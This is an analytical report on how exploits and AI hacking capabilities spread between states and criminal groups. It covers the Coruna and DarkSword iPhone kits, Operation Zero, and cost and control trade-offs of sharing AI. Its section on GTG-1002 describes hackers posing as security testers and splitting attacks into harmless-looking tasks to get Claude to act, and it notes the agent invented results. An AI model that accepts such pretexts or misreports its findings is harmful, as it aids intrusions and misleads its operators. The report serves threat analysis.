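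Williams sold the tools to a Russian broker. The U.S. Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* describes several written contracts that promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency, with a payment on delivery and further regular payments for "follow-on support". The broker evidently expected to need help with the tools after buying them. Williams received $1.3 million, according to the U.S. State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), while his employer lost $35 million.

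Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025, and on 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison (U.S. Justice Department, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*). The same day, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the broker, a St Petersburg company called Operation Zero, along with its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and five associated people and companies.

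Operation Zero advertises that it resells exploits to customers including the Russian government, and says it sells only to buyers outside NATO countries. The Treasury's announcement, *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network*, states that Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user" but doesn't identify the buyer. The Treasury warns that customers could use such tools for ransomware. It also says that Zelenyuk's company has tried to develop ways to extract personal data that people upload to AI applications.

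One person on the sanctions list, Oleg Kucherov, is a suspected member of the Trickbot gang who had previously worked with Operation Zero. If that is right, he links a gang with apparent FSB contacts to a company that sells exploits to the Russian state. In its official notice, OFAC (2026), the Treasury's sanctions office, lists Kucherov for giving support, goods or services to Zelenyuk, not for receiving anything from him. Kucherov may have sold his skills to the broker, as i-Soon's staff sold theirs to Chinese police, without taking any tools back to the gang.

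Another former associate, Azizjon Mamashoyev, set up a second exploit brokerage with operations in Uzbekistan and the United Arab Emirates. Sanctions on one broker may therefore do little to reduce the trade if the people who know the buyers and sellers can start another brokerage elsewhere.

### Were the stolen tools Coruna?

Nobody has publicly shown that the Coruna kit was among the things Williams sold to Operation Zero. TechCrunch raised the possibility that he stole the kit and sold it to Operation Zero, which then sold it to Russian spies and Chinese criminals. Schneier writes that an employee seems to have sold it to the Russian government, although Williams's buyer was a private broker.

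Google's researchers established only that three users had the same kit and how each used it. Courts and the Treasury separately established that Williams sold eight tools to Operation Zero and that the broker resold them to someone. To connect these findings, an investigator would need to show that the eight tools included Coruna or parts of it, and that Operation Zero or one of its customers supplied UNC6353 and UNC6691.

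The dates are consistent with Coruna containing exploits that Williams stole. He was stealing from 2022 to 2025, Coruna's newest parts date from about the end of 2023, and Google first saw the kit in February 2025. Trenchant, the company he stole from, also probably built Coruna. But as Lawfare points out, the Justice Department has not said which exploits he took. Trenchant reportedly worked on exploits for Google's Chrome browser too, so some or all of the eight components he stole may have had nothing to do with iPhones. Coruna contains 23 exploits, but that number doesn't confirm or rule out the link, because one component could contain several exploits.

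The earliest known user, seen by Google, was a customer of a surveillance company with no public connection to Williams or Operation Zero. That company might have bought the kit from a broker, or it might have been the source from which the others got it. The Williams explanation is still the best one available, because Williams was a thief with access and Operation Zero was a broker with suitable customers, but it remains an inference.

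Neither version requires a proxy relationship. UNC6353 may have bought the kit for the Russian state, and UNC6691 may have bought a copy for itself, without the two dealing with each other. Russian intelligence could have given the kit to criminals in China, but there is no public evidence of a motive or a contact.

### EternalBlue and publication

Coruna is usually compared to EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for Microsoft Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, along with other stolen NSA tools. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used the exploit to spread from computer to computer around the world. NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but mainly destroyed data, used it in June.

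EternalBlue was stolen and then published, so anyone with some skill could use it without having intelligence contacts or paying a broker. Its two most famous uses were probably the work of states, since the United States and Britain later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. WannaCry did, however, demand ransoms as a criminal gang would. The case shows how fast a published tool can cause harm, but it is weaker evidence about independent criminals than people often assume.

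EternalBlue also spread much faster through publication than Coruna did by whatever route it took. WannaCry came about a month after EternalBlue's release. A buyer has a reason to keep an exploit from others, at least until the flaw is fixed, but publishing it gives it to every potential attacker at once.

### DarkSword

DarkSword is a chain of exploits that can attack newer iPhone software than Coruna could. A Russian espionage actor has used it alongside Anthropic's Claude model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes how it spread to several users within a few months. In early November 2025, a group called UNC6748 used it against people in Saudi Arabia through a fake Snapchat website. Later that month it appeared in Turkey, in activity linked to the Turkish surveillance company PARS Defense, and in January 2026 a different PARS customer used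 it in Malaysia. UNC6353, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna, was using DarkSword in Ukraine by December 2025.

Three of the six flaws that DarkSword exploits were zero-days when attackers used them, so at least some of its users had much newer exploits than the criminals who used Coruna. Google saw UNC6353, a Russian espionage group, using both kits only about five months apart, which suggests that it has a regular supplier. Operation Zero says it serves this kind of customer, but there is no public evidence that the broker supplied either kit.

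Google doesn't say who made DarkSword or how it spread, but mistakes in the code make its users look like customers adapting different versions of a product that someone else had built. UNC6748's version sometimes sent a phone the wrong exploit. UNC6353's version lacked support for iOS 18.7, which the other users already had in November, and contained a Russian comment suggesting that its programmers did not know whether the kit still needed a particular setting. UNC6353 probably also got its spying program from DarkSword's developers.

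In its March 2026 report, Google names surveillance companies and suspected state hackers as users of DarkSword, but no criminals. Google thinks other surveillance companies or hackers probably have it too. Criminals would find it useful because the spyware UNC6353 used already collects data from cryptocurrency wallets, along with messages and location history.

### How the cases compare

The table adds the Guangdong case, in which a Chinese intelligence officer allegedly gave a hacker a browser exploit.

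| Case | Origin | Route | Time until criminal use | Proxy relationship? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | NSA | Theft, then publication | About one month from publication to WannaCry, which the US and Britain blamed on North Korea | Not needed |
| Williams's eight tools | Trenchant, for the US and its allies | Theft by a manager, sale to Operation Zero, resale | No criminal use shown | None shown; a suspected Trickbot member had worked with the broker |
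| Coruna | Probably Trenchant | Unknown; theft and resale are likely | Ten months after Google's first sighting; about two years after its newest parts | None shown |
| DarkSword | Unknown | Unknown; probably supplied to several customers | No criminal user named by March 2026 | None shown |
| Guangdong hackers' exploit | Supplied by China's Ministry of State Security | Alleged gift from an officer | No criminal use reported | Yes |

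None of these cases combines a gift from a state with criminal use of the tool. The Guangdong hacker had a relationship with the state, but there is no report that he used the exploit for his own profit. The criminals who used Coruna, an espionage kit, to steal money have no known tie to a government. There is therefore better evidence for theft, brokers and publication than for deliberate gifts to proxies. Williams admitted in court to theft and sale, and EternalBlue was published openly.

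These routes are also easier to discover. UNC6691 attacked phones indiscriminately, which gave researchers many chances to find Coruna, and it carelessly used a debug version of the tool. A proxy who used an exploit on ten dissidents for an intelligence service and on a few rich people for himself would be much harder to notice.

The sample is also skewed towards American tools. American prosecutors could charge Williams, and his employer, an American company, could cooperate with them. If a Russian officer took tools home and sold them to a gang, Russian authorities might deal with the matter quietly, or might not mind. The table includes no such case, but that is only weak evidence that such cases are rare.

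The time lags are an even less reliable guide to the future. Only EternalBlue and Coruna have one, and no lag can be measured for tools that criminals never acquire or that they use undetected. iVerify says about half a dozen iPhone hacking kits are circulating on the secondary market at any time, but gives no evidence for the number. If it is roughly right, Coruna and DarkSword are only part of the trade, and there is no way to tell whether the other kits reach criminals sooner, later or never.

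## What AI capability would a state share with criminals, and in what form?

If a state wanted a gang to have AI hacking abilities, it would probably hand over exploits that a model had found, or lend the gang access to a model, long before it gave away the model's weights. An exploit loses most of its value once the software's maker fixes the flaw, and the state can cut off access to a model at any time, but it can't take back copied weights. This prediction is based on the theory of proxies and a few cases that did not involve AI, and it could easily be wrong if an officer is corrupt or the country is at war.

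### How a model differs from an exploit

By the time criminals used the Coruna iPhone kit, it worked only on phones whose owners had not installed updates. An update can't disable a hacking model like this, because whoever has the model can use it to look for another flaw in the updated software. The model loses value over time as defenders use newer models to find and fix the same flaws first, but no single company can cause that with one fix.

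A model also has more uses than an exploit. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had Anthropic's coding agent scout networks, collect passwords, sort stolen data and write up its own work. An officer who gives a hacker a browser exploit knows roughly what the hacker can do with it. If the officer gives him a model instead, the hacker could use it for fraud, blackmail or an attack on a bank in the officer's own country.

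But a model is harder to share than an exploit, which fits in a message and runs on a laptop. The largest models need expensive hardware and people who can check their work. In the 2025 campaign, the agent sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented results, so the hackers had to verify them. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares AI to extra rungs on a ladder, where the other rungs are the expertise, money and infrastructure a group already has. The same model might help an experienced ransomware crew attack many more companies, but give a few teenagers only false reports of successful break-ins.

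### What it takes to run a large model

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how much hardware a large model needs. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights. At 4 bits each, or half a byte, they take up

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

To answer at a useful speed, a model has to fit in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the 1,400 gigabytes of weights alone need at least ten H200s.

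Ten accelerators would not be enough in practice, because they would leave only 10 gigabytes for the text that the model is working on. The published files are also larger than the calculation suggests, at about 1.56 terabytes, because Moonshot stored some parts of the model at higher precision. A user reported on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, that they ran K3 on 16 H200s in two machines. It produced about 17 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second for a single request, and about 147 a second in total across 54 simultaneous requests. One machine with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 accelerators can also run K3, according to *Kimi K3*, a post by the hardware rental company Vast.ai. For large deployments, Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware.

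The table gives rough costs for the main ways of using K3.

| Way of using K3 | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written |
| 16 rented H200s | $40,000 to $79,000 a month |
| 16 small desktop machines | $100,000 to buy |
| Used data-centre accelerators | At least $350,000 |
| 22 new H100s, an older accelerator | $550,000 to $660,000 for the chips alone |
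| A rack of 72 recent accelerators | $3 million to $5 million |

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives the price of Moonshot's service. The rental figures are for a 30-day month at hourly rates listed in Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026), from $3.49 per accelerator at Hyperbolic to about $6.87 at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. IntuitionLabs collected the estimates for the rack. The other purchase prices are the least reliable because they come from a Hugging Face discussion in which some users corrected each other's sums. The person who recommended the desktop machines had not yet run K3 on them.

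Established criminal groups could afford most of these options. Evil Corp's criminal income would have covered any of them many times over. The Chinese contractor i-Soon could have paid for a month's rental with its usual fees for breaking into one to eight email inboxes. A small crew might be able to afford a month or two, but a lone hacker would probably have to use a smaller model or pay Moonshot by the token.

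Money may not be the only obstacle to renting. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a surge in demand for accelerators in 2026 and a 40% rise in the rental price of H100s. Sarı found in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* that the median hourly price of the newest generation rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. A gang has to compete with legitimate companies for this hardware without telling the provider what it wants the machines for.

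A gang that runs its own copy would also pay more than one that uses Moonshot's service. At the speed in the Hugging Face report, 16 H200s would write about 530,000 tokens an hour. Moonshot would charge about $8 for that output, plus a charge for the text the model reads, while the machines would cost at least $56 for the hour. Better software or more simultaneous requests would narrow the gap, because the setup in the report had not reached its limit. In return for the extra money, the gang would get privacy and a model that nobody else could switch off.

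Anyone can download K3, so no state needs to smuggle it to a gang. A state could offer something new only if it had a better model that was still secret, and the benefit would be limited to that model's advantage over the best one the gang could download. Moonshot AI acknowledges in its announcement, *Kimi K3*, that K3 trails the best closed models, and British and American tests found a clear gap in hacking ability. That gap might be very useful to a gang for a few months, until the next open-weight model appears.

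### Six forms of AI capability

Besides weights, a state could pass on hosted access, an agent framework, exploits found by AI, a smaller distilled model or computing power.

| Form | What the recipient needs | Can the state take it back? | Can investigators trace it? | Can the recipient pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a large model | Many accelerators and people who can run them | No | Only with difficulty, unless they find the copy | Yes, by copying the files |
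| Hosted access | An account and some hacking skill | Yes, immediately | Yes, if they obtain logins, payments or server records | Only by sharing the account, until the state closes it |
| Agent framework | A model to plug into it | Only if it depends on the state's servers | Possibly, from its code or habits | Yes |
| Exploits found by AI | The skill to use them and targets with the flaw | Only by getting the flaw fixed | Possibly, if the state has used the same exploit | Yes, in one message |
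| Smaller distilled model | One or a few graphics cards | No | Only with difficulty | Yes, more easily than a large model |
| Computing power | A model and people who can run it | Yes | Yes, through bills, chips or network addresses | Only by reselling time on it |

Copying weights is slow but requires little skill. K3's files would take about 35 hours to send at 100 megabits a second, and would fit on a single portable drive. Woodward and Rogoyski compare open-weight models to the strong encryption software that the United States tried to keep from foreigners in the 1990s. Researchers published the methods, programmers shared the code, and the government had largely dropped the controls by 2000. Weights that a state gives to a gang could spread the same way if anyone in the gang shares them.

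Hosted access is much easier to control. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. An intelligence service with five proxies could more easily cut off just one, by closing that proxy's account and leaving the other four open.

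Whoever runs the servers can watch what users do. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who call this the panopticon effect, after a prison designed so that guards can see every inmate. A state that hosted a model for Tin Lantern, the invented ransomware gang, could read every instruction, block attacks on targets in its own country and keep a copy of whatever the gang stole. Ordinary proxies are hard to supervise, so this oversight could be a strong reason to lend access even to a gang that could afford its own hardware.

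These advantages depend on who runs the servers. If an officer buys Tin Lantern an account with an American AI company, the company can read the gang's instructions to the model and close the account. The officer has then exposed his own operation to a foreign company and given the gang little more than it could buy with a stolen credit card. A state would therefore want to run the model itself or have a friendly domestic company do it.

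An agent framework is easy to copy and can matter as much as the model. The hackers in the 2025 campaign used someone else's model, and their own contribution was mainly a framework that let the model do 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Analysts found the tools in the framework unsophisticated and mostly open source. A gang with good programmers could probably build something similar, so a state would lose little by sharing an ordinary framework, and the gang would gain little from it. Sharing a framework that contains a service's best methods would be riskier, because foreign investigators could learn from it how the service works.

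AI is likely to make exploits easier for intelligence services to give away. A service that has spent a year and a million dollars on a single exploit has good reason to guard it. If a model finds dozens, the service can keep the best ones and give away the rest. Exploits may also stop working sooner, because software makers can search their products with similar models, and a service gains nothing by saving an exploit that will be useless next month. So a service could supply gangs with far more exploits than before without giving them access to its model.

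A distilled model costs much less to run than its parent. One with 30 billion parameters at 4 bits each would need only about 15 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. Its maker could train it for one job, such as writing convincing emails in Polish, and leave out the parent model's other skills. This would limit the damage if the gang misused it, but the state still couldn't take it back. A gang with hosted access could also try to distill the model without permission, so the state would need to watch for unusually large numbers of requests. That risk weakens the case for lending access, though the copy would usually be worse than the original.

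Computing power is most useful to a gang that already has a good model. Now that models as large as K3 are free to download, some gangs may need accelerators more than weights. A state can lend time on its own machines or pay the gang's bill for rented ones, both of which are easy to stop, or it can set up a respectable-looking company to order the hardware.

### Why a state would share or hold back

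Political scientists often describe the use of proxies as a principal-agent problem. A principal (the state) relies on an agent (the gang) whose aims differ from its own and whose work it cannot fully see. The state doesn't know beforehand how reliable the gang is, and may not find out afterwards what the gang did.

The state accepts these problems because it gets extra reach and deniability. Mannan adds that proxies can help a state avoid being subject to international law, or fight when its public has little desire for ordinary war. Chatham House (2026) notes that few rules of international law address non-state actors and that enforcement is weak, a gap scholars have called a "normative safe zone". It considers this one reason proxies appeal to Russia.

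*Can States Calculate the Risks of Using Cyber Proxies?* (2016), an article by Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, describes two dilemmas. The first, the "Promethean dilemma", is that proxies may use the tools a government gives them against that government. The second is escalation, in which a proxy with bolder or less restrained political aims than the government's may exceed its instructions and start a crisis the government did not want.

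Betrayal and exposure are risks too. If Russian intelligence had given Conti the weights of a secret model, the Ukrainian researcher who leaked the gang's messages might have found the weights as well, and Ukraine or anyone else could have used the model against Russia.

Some governments have more to fear from exposure than others. *Accountability and cyber conflict* (2021), by the political scientist William Akoto, argues that leaders are more restrained in using proxies when people at home can hold them to account, and that institutions that can directly threaten their hold on office restrain them most. If Akoto is right, a government secure against elections and public anger would be more willing to give a gang AI capabilities than one that could lose power for doing so.

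A calculation with invented numbers shows why the form of sharing matters. Suppose a job by Tin Lantern is worth 6 points to a service, but there is a one-in-five chance that the gang will misuse the AI, in which case the service would lose 2 points for each month the misuse continued. If the service lends the gang access and cuts it off after a month, the expected loss is 0.2 × 2 × 1 = 0.4 points, so lending is clearly worthwhile. If the service gives the gang weights that stay useful for two years, the expected loss is 0.2 × 2 × 24 = 9.6 points, more than the job is worth. The loss is larger because the service can't end the misuse once the gang has the weights.

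But lending access also makes a state's involvement harder to deny. A state can supervise a gang only by staying in contact with it, and contact leaves logins, payments and server records that somebody could leak. Handing over a disk might leave no trace after the meeting, so a state that cares more about deniability than control may not want to host anything. Exploits suit such a state better because they need no continuing contact and lose their value even if the state does nothing.

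A state would probably share model weights last, and those weights might be from an older model. Once open-weight models had caught up, the state would have less reason to guard that model, just as it has less reason to guard an exploit after the vulnerability is fixed. But the gang would also have less reason to want it.

The help states have allegedly given hackers so far mostly fits this prediction. In the Guangdong case, a Chinese intelligence officer gave a hacker a finished exploit. Two more examples come from charges that the Justice Department announced in December 2025 against a Ukrainian woman accused of working with two pro-Russian hacking groups. She had pleaded not guilty in both cases.

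Prosecutors allege that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, founded, funded and directed one of the groups, CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn (CARR). A man linked to the GRU told CARR's leaders what kinds of victims to attack. His organisation paid for CARR's subscriptions to criminal services that carry out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood websites with traffic until they stop working. Paying for these subscriptions is much like paying for an AI account, and the GRU could have stopped at any time.

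The other group, NoName057(16), had its own attack program, DDoSia. Prosecutors say CISM, a Russian organisation that the president created by order in 2018, helped to develop it. NoName's volunteers around the world downloaded DDoSia and let it use their computers to attack targets chosen by NoName's leaders. The program relied on a network that CISM employees had built. Thousands of people could have had a copy, but the copies would presumably have been little use without the network. A state could design an AI hacking program in the same way, giving volunteers a free program while keeping the model on its own servers.

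These are only three allegations, and none involves AI. DDoSia is also a crude tool that its makers lost little by sharing, so it is weak evidence of how a state would treat its best model. In the Yahoo case, FSB officers allegedly told a hacker how the FSB identifies hackers, which they could never take back. This suggests that states will share things they can't take back if losing control of them would do the state little harm.

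### When a state might give away more

War can make a job valuable enough to justify almost any risk. In the Tin Lantern example, a job worth 12 points instead of 6 would justify sharing even the weights. A country at war may also have less to lose from exposure, because its enemies have already imposed sanctions, and it may want proxies who can keep working if its own servers go down. CARR began in early 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to Lawfare. It started with DDoS attacks and later moved to industrial equipment. Prosecutors blame it for spilling hundreds of thousands of gallons of drinking water in the United States and for an ammonia leak at a meat plant in Los Angeles. Russia evidently accepted considerable risk from CARR, whose members at times included minors. Even so, the only technical help the charges describe is rented.

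Corruption is a more serious problem for the prediction, because officials seeking their own gain may break even strict rules about what to share with proxies. An officer who sells a model to a gang keeps the money, while the rest of the government bears nearly all of the harm. Peter Williams sold Trenchant's exploits even though he earned far less from them than the company lost. A similar insider at an intelligence service might sell a login, which is easy to hide, or copy the weights, which would be worth more and which nobody could revoke.

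A state may also share a capability without anyone deciding to. Prosecutors say that several CISM employees were members of NoName. Such people already know how the tools work and may have the passwords, so nobody has to hand anything over. Pioneer Kitten's hackers likewise worked both for Iran and with ransomware gangs. If hackers like these had a state AI account, they could also use it for ransomware. Their agency might notice if it checked the account's records, but it may not check closely if it lets its hackers earn money on the side.

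Some governments might want harm to spread and not mind losing control of the model. They could publish the weights anonymously, which would make the source harder to prove and give thousands of people the model. The Shadow Brokers did something similar with the NSA's hacking tools in 2017. This would suit a government with powerful enemies and few computer networks of its own, but most states that can build or steal a frontier model have many networks that could be attacked. Publishing the weights would also give the model to rival intelligence services and to defenders who could use it to find and fix flaws. This is the least likely of these cases, though it would probably do the most damage.

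The prediction also assumes that the state has the better AI. If its criminals are more skilled than its services, it has no secret model worth lending, and a gang given hosted access would be using a worse model under supervision. The state might instead provide what the gang can't easily get for itself, such as protection from arrest, accelerators from a government data centre, or hardware imported through a company with no criminal record. An investigator who looked only for a stolen or secret model would miss this kind of help, because the gang would be using a model that anyone could download.

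## Have AI capabilities spread between state and criminal hackers?

State and criminal hackers now use AI agents in much the same way, but there is no public evidence that either side got them from the other. In the known cases, both used models from the same few companies, through their own accounts or stolen ones, and some ran them with free software that anyone can download. A state could still give a gang a much stronger model months before the gang could get one elsewhere.

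Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and Google, which can see what hackers ask their models to do but know much less about rival models or models that hackers run themselves. Both companies also sell AI, and Woodward and Rogoyski link some developers' warnings about dangerous models to the need to attract investment. This commercial interest is a better reason to doubt the companies' broad claims about a new era than their accounts of particular break-ins, which victims and police could contradict.

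### A campaign run mostly by AI

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the Chinese state-sponsored campaign that used its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group behind it GTG-1002. ("GTG" stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's term for hackers who misuse AI.) The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

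The hackers told Claude that they worked for security companies testing their clients' defences. Their framework divided each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate on their own, gave them to several copies of Claude, and kept track of the results. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network, while a human spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude took 2 to 6 hours to copy and sort a database, and the human needed 5 to 20 minutes.

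Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work is based on the pace, number and pattern of the requests. It does not measure how much of that work succeeded, and some of the work produced false findings, such as passwords that did not work.

The GTG-1002 hackers used mostly open-source tools, so a criminal would have needed little from a state to copy them. Anthropic predicted at the time that the techniques would spread. In June 2025, before it detected GTG-1002, the company had already found an extortionist using Claude in break-ins, though a human directed that work much more closely. The idea of hacking with an AI agent therefore did not leak from state hackers to criminals.

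Claude kept organised notes on each attack, including the passwords it had collected and the systems it had found, which made it easy for another person to take over. This suggests how a transfer between state and criminal hackers could happen. Anthropic has evidence that GTG-1002 passed its access to other teams after its first round of spying, though these may have been other units of the same service. If one had been a criminal gang, it would have received access to a network, as ransomware gangs did from Iran's Pioneer Kitten, and Claude's organised notes on that network, but not the AI system that produced both.

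### Spies, extortionists and students in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The hackers used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, an illicit distillation, involved either of its stronger models, Fable and Mythos.

The main state case is GTG-20006, a Russian espionage actor whose activity fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard (also called Cozy Bear), the group that Conti's managers discussed in 2020. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was especially interested in military drones. It stole all the development software for a drone's vision system from one company, then spent several days working out how the system was built.

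GTG-20006 used AI at every stage, from choosing phishing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected its malware, AI agents changed and rebuilt it until the product no longer recognised it. Traditionally, spies had to write a new tool each time defenders detected one, but automation greatly reduces that work.

The Russian actor GTG-20006 used the DarkSword iPhone exploits alongside Claude. DarkSword is the clearest example in Anthropic's report of different hackers having the same advanced tool, and it is an ordinary exploit kit that probably came from a commercial supplier.

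The best criminal comparison is GTG-50014, Anthropic's label for several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched for passwords and keys that developers had left in them. Another broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. These tokens let the holder into an account without a password.

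A gang that can steal access to AI models doesn't need an intelligence officer to provide it, and the affiliates stole some of their access from their victims. Software connects to a hosted model with an API key, a kind of password that also identifies the account to bill. Affiliates stole such keys during several break-ins and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. They paid nothing, and their activity appeared under the victim's name.

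GTG-10007 is harder to classify. Its Chinese-speaking members probably lived in Changsha, and at least two were undergraduates studying computing. They ran what Anthropic calls an exploit foundry, an automated system in which Claude examined the software of security products, suggested possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in a lab. The research continued while the students were away. One project on network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

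Some evidence suggests that the students were working for the Chinese state or hoped to. They scouted foreign government networks, ran 13 agents that gathered public material on subjects such as American military contracts, and formatted the results like intelligence reports. One student had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. But when a member broke in by hand, the victims were all in China, which would be unusual for a Chinese intelligence contractor. They may have been ambitious students building a portfolio. In that case, their capabilities would most likely spread to a future employer and then to the state, much as the contractor i-Soon sold its tools to the police.

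### Google's reports

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026) draws on the company's investigations of break-ins and activity on its own platforms. A criminal group called TeamPCP planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours, using an AI coding chatbot, one prompt and a set of instructions for agents. According to CyberInsider, the group ran the operation from a victim's cloud account and took thousands of credentials belonging to other people and organisations.

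In the same report, Google described a China-linked espionage group that tried to build an agent to explore targets and choose its own next steps, but never got beyond attempts. Other state hackers in the report used AI for more routine jobs. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) mentions an Iranian group that used it to find email addresses and translate deceptive messages, and a Chinese group that used it to profile targets and fix problems during break-ins. These examples make it hard to assume that AI methods start with states and then spread to criminals. They don't show that criminals are ahead in general, since skilled spies are also better at staying out of such reports.

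TeamPCP also released two of its malicious programs, Shai-Hulud and Miasma, to the public. State hackers can download them as easily as criminals can, and Google expects other hackers to imitate the group.

As of September, Google had not seen anyone use AI to find zero-days and then exploit them against real targets without human help. The students in Changsha came close. One of their workflows found flaws in security equipment, and another tried to break into the same kind of equipment at government organisations. But the two were separate, and Anthropic reports only that the students confirmed the new flaws in their own lab.

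In November, a new edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attacks by AI agents had crossed "a significant threshold". Google's researchers had found an unprotected server running a system called exploit_agent. When a software maker released an update, the system identified the flaw it fixed, wrote an exploit and tried it on computers that had not yet installed the update. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) adds that Google also found victims' data on the server but did not disclose how many organisations the operator had broken into. Anyone else who found the server might have been able to copy the system, which is one way a private tool could spread to strangers without a deal.

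Google found two other systems in use. Hackers used one, called CAIRN, against organisations including American aerospace companies, and the other, based on a free program called PentAGI, to scan organisations across Asia for weaknesses. But some AI-written exploits did not work, and the systems often left traces that defenders could recognise.

The November report also describes a trade in stolen AI access. Some victims whose cloud accounts were taken over by criminals faced more than $100,000 in charges in a single day. That is more than it costs to rent enough accelerators to run the open-weight model Kimi K3 for a month. Criminals who can steal that much computing power have little need for a state to provide it.

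### The study of 832 banned accounts

Case studies can't show how common something is, because companies choose the most striking ones. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques, producing 13,873 observations.

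They then scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding together how threatening the user seemed, how much the model had contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

The most common use was preparation, with about 69% of the accounts using Claude to develop tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. But in the second half of the year, users shifted somewhat from writing malware towards work inside networks, such as finding accounts and automatically copying data out.

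Some of the rise from 33% to 56% is probably real, but how much is uncertain. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it. They also included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, which may favour busy and ambitious users. One hacker can also have several accounts. The study covers only people whom Anthropic caught using Claude, so it can't show how many hackers use AI or what the uncaught ones do.

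GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 although it used only 30 of the catalogue's techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It stood out because its framework let Claude carry out one step after another. Where hackers get their frameworks therefore matters a great deal for the spread of dangerous capabilities.

### Did this way of working spread from states?

State hackers, profit-seeking criminals and political activists have each run large operations with AI agents. Anthropic goes further, writing that the operating model it saw in 2025 "has now proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". The evidence supports only the more modest claim, because a single example is enough for a whole class to count, and Anthropic calls its cases notable and novel, not typical. The cases also include only hackers who used Claude, because those are the ones Anthropic can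 see.

Anthropic does not claim that the method passed from one group to the next, as "proliferated" might suggest, and says that its hacking cases "shared no connection". It points to public frameworks such as PentAGI, which coordinates AI agents for penetration testing (where a client pays someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses). Anyone who downloads such a framework gets much of what GTG-1002 had to build. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes attackers using ARTEX, another framework made for penetration testing.

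GTG-50029, a French-speaking political activist with no known state backing, attacked European political parties, media organisations and the companies that supply their software. Working alone with public agent software and stolen API keys, the activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and developed an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites.

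Hackers also often develop similar capabilities independently. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates pursued the same kind of crime with similar methods, yet each seemed to have built their own tools. If people in the same criminal network don't share tools, similar methods are poor evidence that a gang and an intelligence service do.

Criminals and spies would improve at the same time even if they never communicated, because when Anthropic releases a better model, all its customers can use it at once, including the hackers it has not yet caught. John Hultquist, the Google analyst, assumes in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that every hacking group uses AI. If he is right, investigators can learn almost nothing about a gang's ties to a state from finding AI in its toolkit.

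### What a real transfer would look like

The most useful evidence of a transfer would be an account, a piece of private code or a person connecting state and criminal hackers, though even these connections can have innocent explanations.

| Evidence | What would suggest a transfer | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared account or key | The same login spies on a ministry one week and extorts a company the next, and an intelligence service pays for it | Both sides bought or stole the same key |
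| Private code | A gang's framework contains unpublished instructions, notes or mistakes from a state's framework | The gang copied an exposed server, or the same model wrote similar code for both |
| Shared operator | One person runs the state's agents and the gang's | The person changed jobs and took only general skills along |
| Unusual ability | A gang suddenly does something that only a state's secret model is known to do | A new open-weight model, a stolen login or a skilled recruit |

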